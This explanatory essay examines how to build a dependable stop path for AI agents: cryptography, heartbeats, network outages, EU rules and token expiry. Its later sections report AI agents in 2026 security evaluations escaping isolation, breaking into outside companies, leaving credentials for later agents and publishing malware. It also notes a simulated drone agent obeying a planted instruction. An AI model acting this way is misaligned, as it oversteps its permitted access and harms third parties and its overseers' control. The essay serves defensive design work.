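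The same method might have caught some of them if somebody had applied it to that code. A contract for the HMAC check would need one line, "return true only if the values are equal", and nobody could have proved that the faulty code satisfied it. Verifying all of OpenVPN would be harder, given that SRLabs found the code challenging to understand without consulting the developers. A controller that accepts only three or four commands could use a far smaller program, for which a full proof looks much more realistic.

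### Does the mathematics still hold?

Nobody has proved that any cipher in TLS is secure. Cryptographers trust these ciphers because many people have tried to break them and failed. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems that people had failed to settle for decades, so they might also break the ciphers.

The most striking result was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions, grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, and a computer checked the proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. For any c above zero, the new method takes less time than 2^(cn) when n is large enough.

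Finding a cipher's key can be written as a 3-SAT problem, so the result sounds alarming. The numbers are less so. One widely used circuit for AES-128 has about 37,000 logic gates, and a translation into 3-SAT needs roughly one variable for each gate. An attacker can already find the key by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities. To beat that, the new method's exponent at this size would have to be below 128, or

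128 / 37,000 ≈ 0.35% of n

The theorem guarantees that the exponent eventually falls below 0.35% of n, but not that it does so by n = 37,000. The n required could be far larger than that of any problem a computer could store.

TLS does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the hardest cases of 3-SAT, while a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. Russell Impagliazzo, who later formulated the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, made this distinction in 1995 in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*. He described possible worlds in which some problems are extremely hard but secure encryption is impossible. The classic Diffie–Hellman exchange doesn't depend on exponential hardness either. Mathematicians have long known attacks on it that take less than exponential time, and cryptographers responded by using numbers thousands of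 bits long. Standards bodies set key lengths by how much computation the best known attack requires, without relying on a hypothesis about 3-SAT.

On 5 October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which disproves two other hypotheses with a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced. TLS relies on neither 3SUM nor APSP. The time for 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero, drops from about n² to n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the time, even if the new method had no overhead.

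Machine learning has had some success against ciphers themselves. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network that improved attacks on Speck32/64, a small cipher that TLS doesn't use, but only on a version reduced from 22 rounds to 11. As of early December 2026, no AI result appears to have broken a full-strength primitive used in TLS 1.3. Linuxiac's *OpenVPN 2.7.10 Fixes Security Vulnerabilities and DCO Crashes* (2026) describes fixes for crashes and configuration faults in OpenVPN's 2 December release and mentions no cipher replacement.

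Forty years of failed attempts by the best human mathematicians to find a faster attack are less reassuring now that AI has found things they missed. The next few years of AI cryptanalysis will be a better test.

### Quantum computers

The threat from quantum computers is better understood. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that would break Diffie–Hellman, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, given a large enough machine. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, estimated that a machine with fewer than a million qubits could break a common size of RSA key in under a week. His 2019 estimate was 20 million qubits. The quantum computers of 2025 had around a thousand, so such a machine was still far off, but the estimated number of qubits needed had fallen twentyfold without relying on new hardware.

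Ciphers such as AES and ChaCha20 are much less exposed to quantum attack. The best general attack halves the effective key length in theory, but it is hard to divide among many machines, and the US standards agency NIST expects AES-128 to remain secure for decades. In August 2024, NIST published replacements for the vulnerable methods: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to find out by 2028 what they need to replace, move their most important systems by 2031, and finish by 2035.

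Most of the effort so far has gone into key agreement, because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists. TLS connections increasingly combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so an attacker has to break both. The elliptic curve still protects against conventional attacks if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM's newer mathematics. In 2022 Castryck and Decru broke SIKE, another candidate for the NIST standard, with an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core. OpenSSL has offered the combined method by default since version 3.5, and OpenVPN can use it through OpenSSL.

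For a stop path, preventing forged commands matters more than keeping old ones secret. Someone who learns in 2040 that an operator sent STOP in 2026 can do little harm, but someone who can compute the operator's private key from the certificate can send RESUME. The priority is therefore to replace the signatures before the first capable quantum computer starts work. This may be no problem for a laptop that the company replaces every four years. A controller built into machinery that runs for twenty years is likely to still be in use by then, so it needs room for post-quantum signatures. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519.

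OpenVPN's tls-crypt option offers some protection in the meantime. An attacker who doesn't have the shared key can't take part in the handshake, even with a quantum computer. OpenVPN's manual calls this "poor man's" post-quantum security, since it fails if any client's copy of the key leaks.

### Fixed or updatable?

Keeping trained models out of the control path was meant to make its behaviour predictable, and the most predictable program is one that nobody can change. An attacker can't install anything on a controller whose code is in read-only memory, but the controller also keeps every flaw it shipped with. OpenVPN fixed security flaws in four releases between September and December 2026. The first fixed seven, according to Borisov's *OpenVPN 2.7.7 Released with Seven Security Fixes*, and the last fixed three. An endpoint made read-only in August would still have all of these flaws, and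 anyone could read about them online.

If the controller accepts updates, the update path needs at least as much protection as the operator's key, because an update can replace the stop function.

Legitimate updates can also do harm. OpenVPN 2.7.9, a security release, introduced a fault that could prevent some Windows clients from connecting. An operator with an affected laptop would have lost the stop path by installing the update, and the fix came only four weeks later, in 2.7.10. A July repair of one memory fault was incomplete, and the packages in Debian's stable releases still lacked the second fix when it was ready, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-84471*. Ubuntu's *USN-8540-1* tells users to restart OpenVPN after installing a fix, which interrupts the tunnel. A company with only one tunnel cannot send STOP during the restart.

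Engineers commonly divide the device's software in two. A small program in permanent memory does nothing except check the signature on the rest, which can change. This makes the permanent part small enough to verify, but its signature method has to stay secure for as long as the hardware is in use. The US National Security Agency recommends hash-based signatures for firmware. Their security depends only on a hash function, and quantum computers barely threaten them.

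The division leaves open how fast updates should arrive. If a technician must install each one by hand at the controller, a remote attacker can't send a false update, but old flaws stay open for months, as they often do in servers' management controllers. That delay is getting more dangerous. Fillinger's fix for the identity flaw was on a public mailing list on 5 September 2026, and the release containing it came out on 7 October, as Linuxiac's *OpenVPN 2.7.8 Released with Certificate and Windows Security Fixes* (2026) reports. During that month, anyone could study the flaw, with or without an AI tool, while most users had no new version to install.

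## What happens when the link is lost or overloaded?

Cryptography can't guarantee delivery, so a STOP command may never reach the controller even if the keys are sound and the endpoints are fully patched. A digger can cut the cable, an overloaded router can discard traffic, a third party's router can fail to forward it, an attacker can jam a radio link, and a flaw in the VPN software can crash an endpoint.

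### An unanswered STOP

Suppose the operator sends STOP to the purchasing agent's controller and gets no answer. The operator can't tell from the office whether the command was lost or the controller blocked the agent and only its acknowledgement was lost.

The two generals problem, a thought experiment, shows that further messages can't remove the doubt on both sides. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley that the enemy holds. They win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone is destroyed. They can communicate only through messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes nine o'clock, but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, and then has the same worry about whether it arrived.

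Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published a proof in 1975 that no finite exchange of messages solves the two generals problem. If any plan always worked, there would be one that used the fewest messages. In that plan, the general who sends the last message can't find out whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack either way too, or the sender might attack alone. The last message therefore makes no difference, and leaving it out gives a working plan with fewer messages, which contradicts the assumption that the original plan used the fewest.

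The operator is better off than the generals, because the controller can block the agent as soon as STOP arrives, without first checking that the operator knows it arrived. The operator then needs only one authenticated acknowledgement to know that STOP got through. Until that comes, the operator can keep sending STOP, provided a second STOP doesn't reverse the first, as it might with Forzani's switch. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million, but resending doesn't help if the cable is cut.

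The difficulty returns when another action must wait until the agent has stopped. Suppose the company keeps a spare agent to take over the invoices. If the operator starts the spare without an acknowledgement that the first agent has stopped, both may pay the same supplier, but if the operator waits for the acknowledgement, the invoices may go unpaid for as long as the link is down.

### Silence as a command

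The usual safeguard against a lost link is a heartbeat, a short message the operator's end sends at regular intervals to show it is still connected. If the controller receives no heartbeat for a set time, it puts the agent into a predefined safe state. Engineers call this design fail-safe. The timers on the rescue robot and the miniature vehicle work this way, whereas OpenVPN's keepalive only restarts the connection.

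With a heartbeat, the operator can stop the agent even when no messages get through. The operator stops sending heartbeats, waits for the time limit plus a margin, and then starts the spare agent. This relies on the controller and its clock, but not on the link. The 1975 proof still holds, because the operator can be certain that the agent has stopped but never that it is still running.

The heartbeat also means that an attacker who blocks the link stops the agent instead of keeping it running. That is clearly the better way for a dangerous agent to fail, but it lets anyone who can disrupt the company's internet connection halt its purchasing.

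A heartbeat has to be recent as well as genuine, since TLS accepts a message that someone has delayed. The controller can check that it is recent by sending a fresh random number that the next heartbeat must contain, much as the licensed chip does. Even then, the heartbeat normally comes from a program, so it is evidence that the laptop is connected but not that anyone is watching the agent.

A learned component is poorly suited to running the timer. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, let language models fly drones by calling functions such as "take off". When they asked the models to hold for about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that, and 53 ended the hold before eight seconds. A language model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another function call. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that code beneath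 the model must handle anything with a deadline.

### The price of false alarms

Heartbeats get lost by chance as well, and then the controller stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Suppose the laptop sends one heartbeat a second, the network loses each with probability p = 1%, independently of the others, and the controller stops the agent after k misses in a row. Let E_k be the average number of seconds before this happens by accident. The count must first reach k − 1, which takes E_{k−1} seconds on average. A second later, either another heartbeat is missing and the agent stops, or one arrives and the count starts again from zero:

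E_k = E_{k−1} + 1 + (1 − p) E_k

Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives

E_k = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ

For three misses, the sum is 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,100 seconds, or 11.7 days. The table gives the results for other limits.

| Misses in a row before a stop | Delay once the link fails | One agent stops falsely about every | A fleet of 1,000 has a false stop about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 seconds | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds |
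| 3 | 3 seconds | 11.7 days | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 4 seconds | 3.2 years | 28 hours |
| 5 | 5 seconds | 320 years | 117 days |

A false stop every 17 minutes comes to about 85 a day. If a person needs ten minutes to check and restart each agent, that is more than fourteen hours of work daily, and somebody will soon be tempted to switch the mechanism off. Each extra second of delay makes false stops about a hundred times rarer, so a five-second limit is probably a good choice for an agent that pays invoices. It is harder to justify for a car, which at 50 kilometres an hour travels another 28 metres in the two extra seconds.

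The calculation depends on losses being independent, but real links often lose many messages in a row. A link that works perfectly except for one 14.4-minute outage a day also loses 1% of its heartbeats. It would stop the agent every day, whether the limit is three missed heartbeats or five, although the formula gives 320 years between stops for a limit of five. Only a limit longer than the outage would prevent this, and a misbehaving agent could then keep running for a quarter of an hour after losing contact. If the whole fleet uses that link, all 1,000 agents stop at the same time.

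A backup link also helps less if the same fault can take down both links. If two links are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If half of each link's downtime has a common cause, such as damage to a cable that carries both, the company has no link for about 44 hours a year.

### Control paths that failed with the network

On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost its main network and its out-of-band network at the same time. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the private network between its data centres, took down every backbone connection. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug (Facebook, 2021).

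A fail-safe rule then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, stop announcing themselves to the internet when they can't reach the data centres, because that normally means their own site's connection is faulty. This time every site lost contact with the data centres at once, so all the DNS servers withdrew, and nobody could find Facebook's servers even though the DNS servers were still working. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate.

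Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where security measures slowed the repair by making the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even with physical access. Facebook considered a slower recovery acceptable in return for better everyday security. It didn't explain why the out-of-band network had failed too. The company regularly rehearsed the loss of a whole region, which helped it restore services gradually without overloading the electrical systems, but it had never rehearsed the loss of the backbone.

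Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian regulator, explains the double failure at the telephone and internet company Rogers on 8 July 2022. Staff deleted a filter while cleaning up the settings of some routers, and the resulting flood of routing data crashed the network's core routers within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls, and the outage lasted about 26 hours. The change was the sixth step of a seven-step upgrade that Rogers had first rated as high-risk. Because the earlier steps had gone well, the company's risk algorithm rated this one as low-risk, so staff did not have to test it in a laboratory.

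The management network Rogers used to repair its equipment ran over the same core network and failed with it. The operations centre had no backup connection from another provider. Staff struggled to talk to one another because their phones also used the Rogers network, so the company had to send them SIM cards from other mobile operators. They took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they couldn't at first access the failed routers' error logs. Rogers has since built a physically separate management network and bought backup links from other companies.

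So a path can look out-of-band on a diagram and still share cables and routers with the network it is supposed to help restore. The company with the purchasing agent could easily make the same mistake. Its office line, the controller's network port, the DNS service that finds the controller, and the on-call operator's phone might all depend on one provider. The company may not discover this until the main network fails, unless it tests by switching that network off and trying to send STOP.

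### Too many requests for the people at the other end

A link can also work while the people answering it fall behind. On 20 December 2025, a power failure across nearly a third of San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee and wait for the answer before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to the congestion.

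Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined at a hearing on 9 January to tell California's regulator how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That number overstates the effect of the backlog because it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

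Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended the service. A backlog can appear this suddenly because it grows only when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. They keep up if 35 arrive each minute, but if 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour it holds 600 requests, and the next car waits 15 minutes.

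Waymo now has an alert for sudden surges in such requests, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer. This reduces the load on staff by leaving more decisions to the car. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who thinks the blackout is a reason to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. The same overload could affect any agent that needs a person's approval for risky actions, and an operator's STOP should not have to wait behind approval requests.

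### When stopping is itself dangerous

A driverless car that waits at a junction, as its designers intended, may block a fire engine. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves. In its own filing, San Francisco counted three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, and described long waits for the city's emergency dispatchers.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan and could not move, Reuters (2026) reported. Some riders were stuck on an expressway, and there were minor collisions, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). AP reported that one rider's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into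 heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure". Apollo Go's customer service cited network abnormalities, according to EVMagz, but Baidu had not confirmed this at the time. The case shows how much trouble a simultaneous stop can cause, but without that confirmation it is not evidence of what happens when a link is lost.

A lost connection probably caused hundreds of Porsche cars in Russia to fail in late November 2025, when they would not start or shut down soon after starting. *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that, according to the dealership group Rolf, the cars had lost the satellite connection to their alarm modules. *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert* (Ynetnews) says the modules treated the loss of reception as a sign of theft or jamming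 and immobilised the engines. Nobody has established why the signal disappeared. In *Remember Jeep?*, de Wet (2025) suspects jamming and expects no proper investigation because of sanctions. Rolf suggested that it might have been deliberate, but no evidence for that has emerged.

Whether a system should stop on silence depends on what the silence is likely to mean. Let q be the probability that the system really needs stopping when contact is lost, H the harm if it then carries on, and C the cost of stopping it for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when

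q × H > (1 − q) × C

For the Porsches, q was tiny. Thieves don't steal hundreds of cars in several cities at once, so the loss of that many signals together points to an outage. But each module, like each of Facebook's DNS servers, could detect only its own loss of signal. For the purchasing agent, C is small, perhaps some late orders and an annoyed supplier, so stopping on silence is reasonable even if most silences are harmless.

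For a drone in the air, C is very high if stopping means cutting the motors. Autopilots therefore follow a lost-link rule, which typically makes the aircraft hover, land, return to its launch point or finish its flight plan. None of these suits every flight. Landing may put the drone in a lake or on a road, and hovering only works until the battery runs down. For large drones that share airspace with other aircraft, predictability matters most, because air traffic controllers have to keep the route clear. In the United States, such a drone can signal a lost link with transponder code 7400.

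Ramos Silva and Burke built a server that checks every command from the language model before passing it to the drone. When the server's data on the drone is out of date, it refuses commands that start motion or add energy, but still accepts those that bring the drone down or home. An emergency stop that lands the drone or sends it back needs no confirmation. Cutting the motors needs confirmation, but the server requests it from the model, not a person. In simulation, a model following a planted instruction confirmed the command and cut the drone's motors. For real flights, the team relied on other safeguards: a safety pilot with a radio kill switch, netted cages in which the drones flew below three metres, and advance tests of how the drones' ArduPilot and PX4 autopilots responded to link loss.

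The server can also hold an entire flight plan, so that a flight continues if the program that ordered it loses its connection. In one test, a script that used no AI model started a 37.8-minute flight, which finished even though the script was disconnected for four minutes. This helps complete missions, but anyone relying on that connection to stop the drone would have been unable to do so for those four minutes.

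A design can go further and let the machine carry on under its own judgement. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Centralized–Distributed Control for Lifelong MAPF over Wireless Connections*, simulated warehouse robots that follow a small on-board neural network and receive corrections from a central computer when the radio link allows. When the warehouse is crowded and bandwidth is scarce, these robots complete more tasks than robots with purely on-board control. Training also deducts points for failed communication, so it gives a robot no direct reason to avoid contact. But carrying on is the wrong default for a stop path, because a lost link leaves a learned component in charge when STOP can't get through. A fixed timer that eventually overrides the neural network would limit how long that lasts.

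### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Under section 1.2.6 of its third annex, neither the loss of a machine's power or network connection nor its return may lead to a hazardous situation. Among other things, the manufacturer has to ensure that:

- the machine does not start unexpectedly;
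- nothing prevents it from stopping if someone has already given the stop command;
- no moving part, and nothing that the machine is holding, falls or flies off;
- its protective devices remain fully effective or give a stop command.

This section prescribes a result, and the manufacturer has to work out the right response in a risk assessment. It does not require every machine to halt as soon as contact is lost. A crane that dropped its load when the network failed would break the rule, and so would a robot arm that kept swinging towards a worker.

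The provisions on stopping are stricter. Stop controls must take priority over start controls. Most machines need an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode, and that halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. After other stoppages, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard, so a robot could resume work when its heartbeat signal returns.

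Under section 3.2.4 of the same annex, autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift, must also let a supervisor receive information about it remotely. HMS Networks, which sells industrial network equipment, describes this requirement as a function for safe remote stopping.

The regulation also always requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. For ordinary logic units that perform safety functions, the manufacturer can sometimes do the assessment itself.

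The regulation does not cover many of today's AI agents. It excludes aircraft, as well as road vehicles and information technology equipment that other EU laws cover. It would therefore apply to a factory robot with learned behavior, but not to a robotaxi, a drone or the rented server that runs the purchasing agent.

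## Does a command that arrives stop the agent?

Even if the link holds and the purchasing agent's controller acts on STOP within a second, the controller can stop only what its enforcement point controls. A relay on the server's power cable can shut down that server but not a program the agent started last week on another machine.

It may also be unclear how much the word "agent" covers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, applies the word to an agent that another agent has created, including a copy of its creator, and to a group of agents acting together. It adds that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026. An operator who sends STOP to one address may therefore reach only part of the agent.

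### Power, network, model and credentials

Suppose the agent's program runs on the rented server and its model runs at a provider. By noon, the agent has started a sub-agent on a second rented machine to compare prices, set up a short script on that machine to reorder paper at regular intervals, and instructed the bank to pay an invoice on Friday. The table shows what happens to each if the controller makes only one cut.

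| | Cut the server's power | Block the server's network | Revoke the model provider's key | Revoke the agent's logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's program on the server | Stops | Runs, but reaches nothing outside | Runs, but gets no new decisions | Runs, but loses access as its tokens expire |
| Sub-agent on the second machine | Continues | Continues | Gets no new decisions, if it uses the same key | Loses access as its tokens expire, if it uses the same logins |
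| Reordering script | Continues | Continues | Continues | Fails once its token expires, if it uses the same logins |
| Friday's payment | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| A copy of the agent with its own model and accounts | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Cutting the power works whatever state the server's software is in. But many hosting services treat a server that goes down as a fault and start a replacement, which may launch the agent again. Cutting the power also erases the server's working memory, which may hold the only list of what the agent had started elsewhere.

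Blocking the network preserves that memory for investigators, though the agent can still change or delete files on the server. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the controller has to close the open ones as well. Messages the agent has queued may go out as soon as somebody lifts the block.

Revoking the model provider's key has a wider effect, because it affects every program that uses the key, on any machine. It doesn't stop programs that need no model, such as a ten-line script that can keep reordering paper for years. An agent with money or spare computing power might also switch to another provider or run a model itself.

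Of the four cuts, only revoking the logins stops the script. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* lists revocation alongside isolating the agent from the company's other systems, and warns that such measures can also disrupt legitimate work. Revocation doesn't affect accounts the agent has opened for itself, which the company may not know about.

All four cuts still do not stop Friday's payment, which only the bank can now cancel, or the independent copy, which someone has to find before they can stop it.

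### The hour after the shutdown

An agent often exchanges its password or main key for an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts in their place for a limited time, commonly about an hour. In a widely used design, the token contains the holder's permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's signature. The supplier's system checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but it means the issuer can't cancel a token it has already granted, though it can refuse to grant new ones.

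| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent gets a token for the supplier's ordering system, valid until 15:00, and gives a copy to the script on the second machine |
| 14:10 | STOP arrives; the controller cuts the server's power and revokes the agent's logins |
| 14:11 | The operator's screen shows that the server is off |
| 14:15 | The script places an order; the signature is genuine and the token has 45 minutes left, so the supplier's system accepts it |
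| 14:25 to 14:55 | The script places four more orders, ten minutes apart |
| 15:00 | The token expires |
| 15:05 | The script's next order fails, and so does its request for a new token |

The server stopped at once, but the supplier received five more orders over the next 50 minutes.

STOP can come at any point in a token's life. If the agent renews a token of lifetime L just as the old one expires, the time left is equally likely to be anything between zero and L, so it averages L/2, or 30 minutes here. An agent that deals with several services holds several tokens, and the last one to expire determines when its access ends. For n tokens issued at unrelated times, the average wait is

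L × n / (n + 1)

With ten one-hour tokens, that comes to about 55 minutes.

Five-minute tokens would limit the wait to five minutes. But the agent would need new ones twelve times as often, and an outage of more than five minutes at the issuer would lock out every agent that depends on it. Heartbeats involve a similar tradeoff, since a quicker stop also means more false stops. Some issuers instead notify services when they revoke a login. Microsoft's notices can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, and they work only with services that support them.

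The Redpanda gateway avoids the problem for the keys it withholds from the agent, because the agent has no copies of them to use after the gateway stops forwarding its requests.

### Who can make each cut

A company can't make all of these cuts on its own. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts shutdown mechanisms into "intervention levels". These range from the hardware and buildings an AI system needs to the software and networks it acts through. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

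An action at any level can be narrow or broad. Feldgoise and colleagues compare blocking one internet address with disconnecting many, and disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a whole data centre. The table applies their scheme to the purchasing agent.

| Level | Who can act | Narrow action | Broad action | Who else the broad action affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and hardware | The hosting provider, or the company through its controller | Switch off one server | Switch off the data centre | Every other customer in the building |
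| Network | The company, the hosting provider or an internet provider | Block one address | Block a range of addresses | Everyone who uses that range |
| Model | The model provider | Revoke one customer's key | Withdraw the model | Every business that uses the model |
| Harness | The company or the software's maker | Disable one installation | Disable the product everywhere | All its other users |
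| Outside accounts | The bank, the suppliers and other websites | Freeze one account | Refuse all automated orders | Other customers' agents |

The operator's tunnel reaches only the company's own controller. To reach anything else, someone has to contact another organisation, which must then believe the caller. At night, this could take longer than the token remains valid. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want whoever orders a shutdown to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result.

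The right level also depends on the incident. Blocking an address or restricting access to the model may be enough to stop a person who misuses a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between the parties that control them. For data centres, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both kill switches on chips and limits on the connections between them. Such limits could slow a model spread across many chips without shutting any of them down, but they would not affect a small program on an ordinary server.

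### What remained after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents from several laboratories reached the systems of outside companies during cybersecurity tests. Some got past a barrier, and others had internet access, either by mistake or by design. Readers can infer from the laboratories' reports which of the agents' activity a stop at the original host would have ended.

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of both companies' systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July, a day after an alert.

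By then, Hugging Face's own staff had dealt with the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how they removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced stolen credentials. They did not yet know which model was behind the attack, so they could hardly have asked its operator to stop it. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on 12 July, it could have kept the agents out of Hugging Face's source code, which they reached the next day. Hugging Face would still have had to clean up what the agents had already done.

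OpenAI's own work also continued after the stop on 20 July. Within hours, its staff ended six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used four accounts on four services outside its network, one as a relay and another to store data. Switching off the agents' computers would not have closed any of these four accounts.

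OpenAI also missed one saved version of the model it was trying to stop. Staff had reported by 23 July that every workload involving the model family was shut down, but on 29 July they found this version still running, with little traffic, and shut it down too. If a laboratory can overlook one of its own models for six days, an ordinary company could easily overlook a sub-agent.

Material left behind by one agent can also help later ones. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to a shared system. The UK's AI Security Institute saw something similar in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used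 them. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed.

AISI staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of an alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Ending the evaluation removed a server that GPT-5.6 Sol had set up on its test machine and made reachable from the internet. But the material on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, stayed there until AISI and GitHub removed it.

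Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public registry during a test. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems unconnected with the test before the registry's own security removed it. Stopping the model right after publication would not have withdrawn the package, but it would have prevented the model from then using credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

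Anthropic's later assessment covers four incidents. Each run involved a single instance of Claude and lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to send a stop command. Nobody sent one, because Anthropic discovered the incidents only when it later reviewed its records. The earliest incident dated from January and was discovered in August.

Some damage remains after an agent is shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at one company. A Meta model altered another company's internal environment, according to sources cited in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The owners of the affected systems have to find and reverse the changes, and they need a backup to restore deleted data.

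It is good when a model decides by itself to stop an attack, but an operator can't count on it. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May and stopped after determining that they were real, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026). Google was one of the last big labs to report such a lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). An Anthropic research model also stopped by itself, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

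### Starship and Triton

Other fields have long used safety systems that are independent of the machine they stop, and these can also fail at the last step. SpaceX's Starship rocket carried one on its first full test flight, on 20 April 2023. The system tracks the rocket's path and destroys the rocket if it strays, so that it can't fall on people.

Starship strayed, and the system issued a destruct command. In a letter to SpaceX, the US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses such launches, noted an "unexpected delay" before the rocket broke up (FAA, 2023). Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds. Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers, reported that, according to SpaceX, the system had fired all its detonators as expected. No full official account was public when the magazine went to press that autumn.

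If SpaceX's account is right, the decision, the command and the detonators all worked, but the rocket stayed intact. A sensor on the detonators would have indicated success even so. The FAA closed its investigation in September 2023 with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system.

In 2017, attackers installed malicious software called Triton on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such controllers are separate from the computers that run the plant. They read their own sensors and shut the process down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. Triton let the attackers change the controllers' programs, so they might have been able to prevent a shutdown in an emergency.

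No emergency occurred, so nobody learned what would have happened in one. In August 2017, the attackers' software caused a mismatch between processors that should have agreed, and the controllers shut the plant down, as they were designed to do after an internal fault. Investigators then discovered the intrusion. An earlier shutdown in June had looked like a hardware problem.

The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes. A test that only checked whether the controllers could shut the plant down would have missed this. The purchasing agent's controller could similarly pass its annual test in January and accept an unauthorised update in February.

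### Testing the whole path

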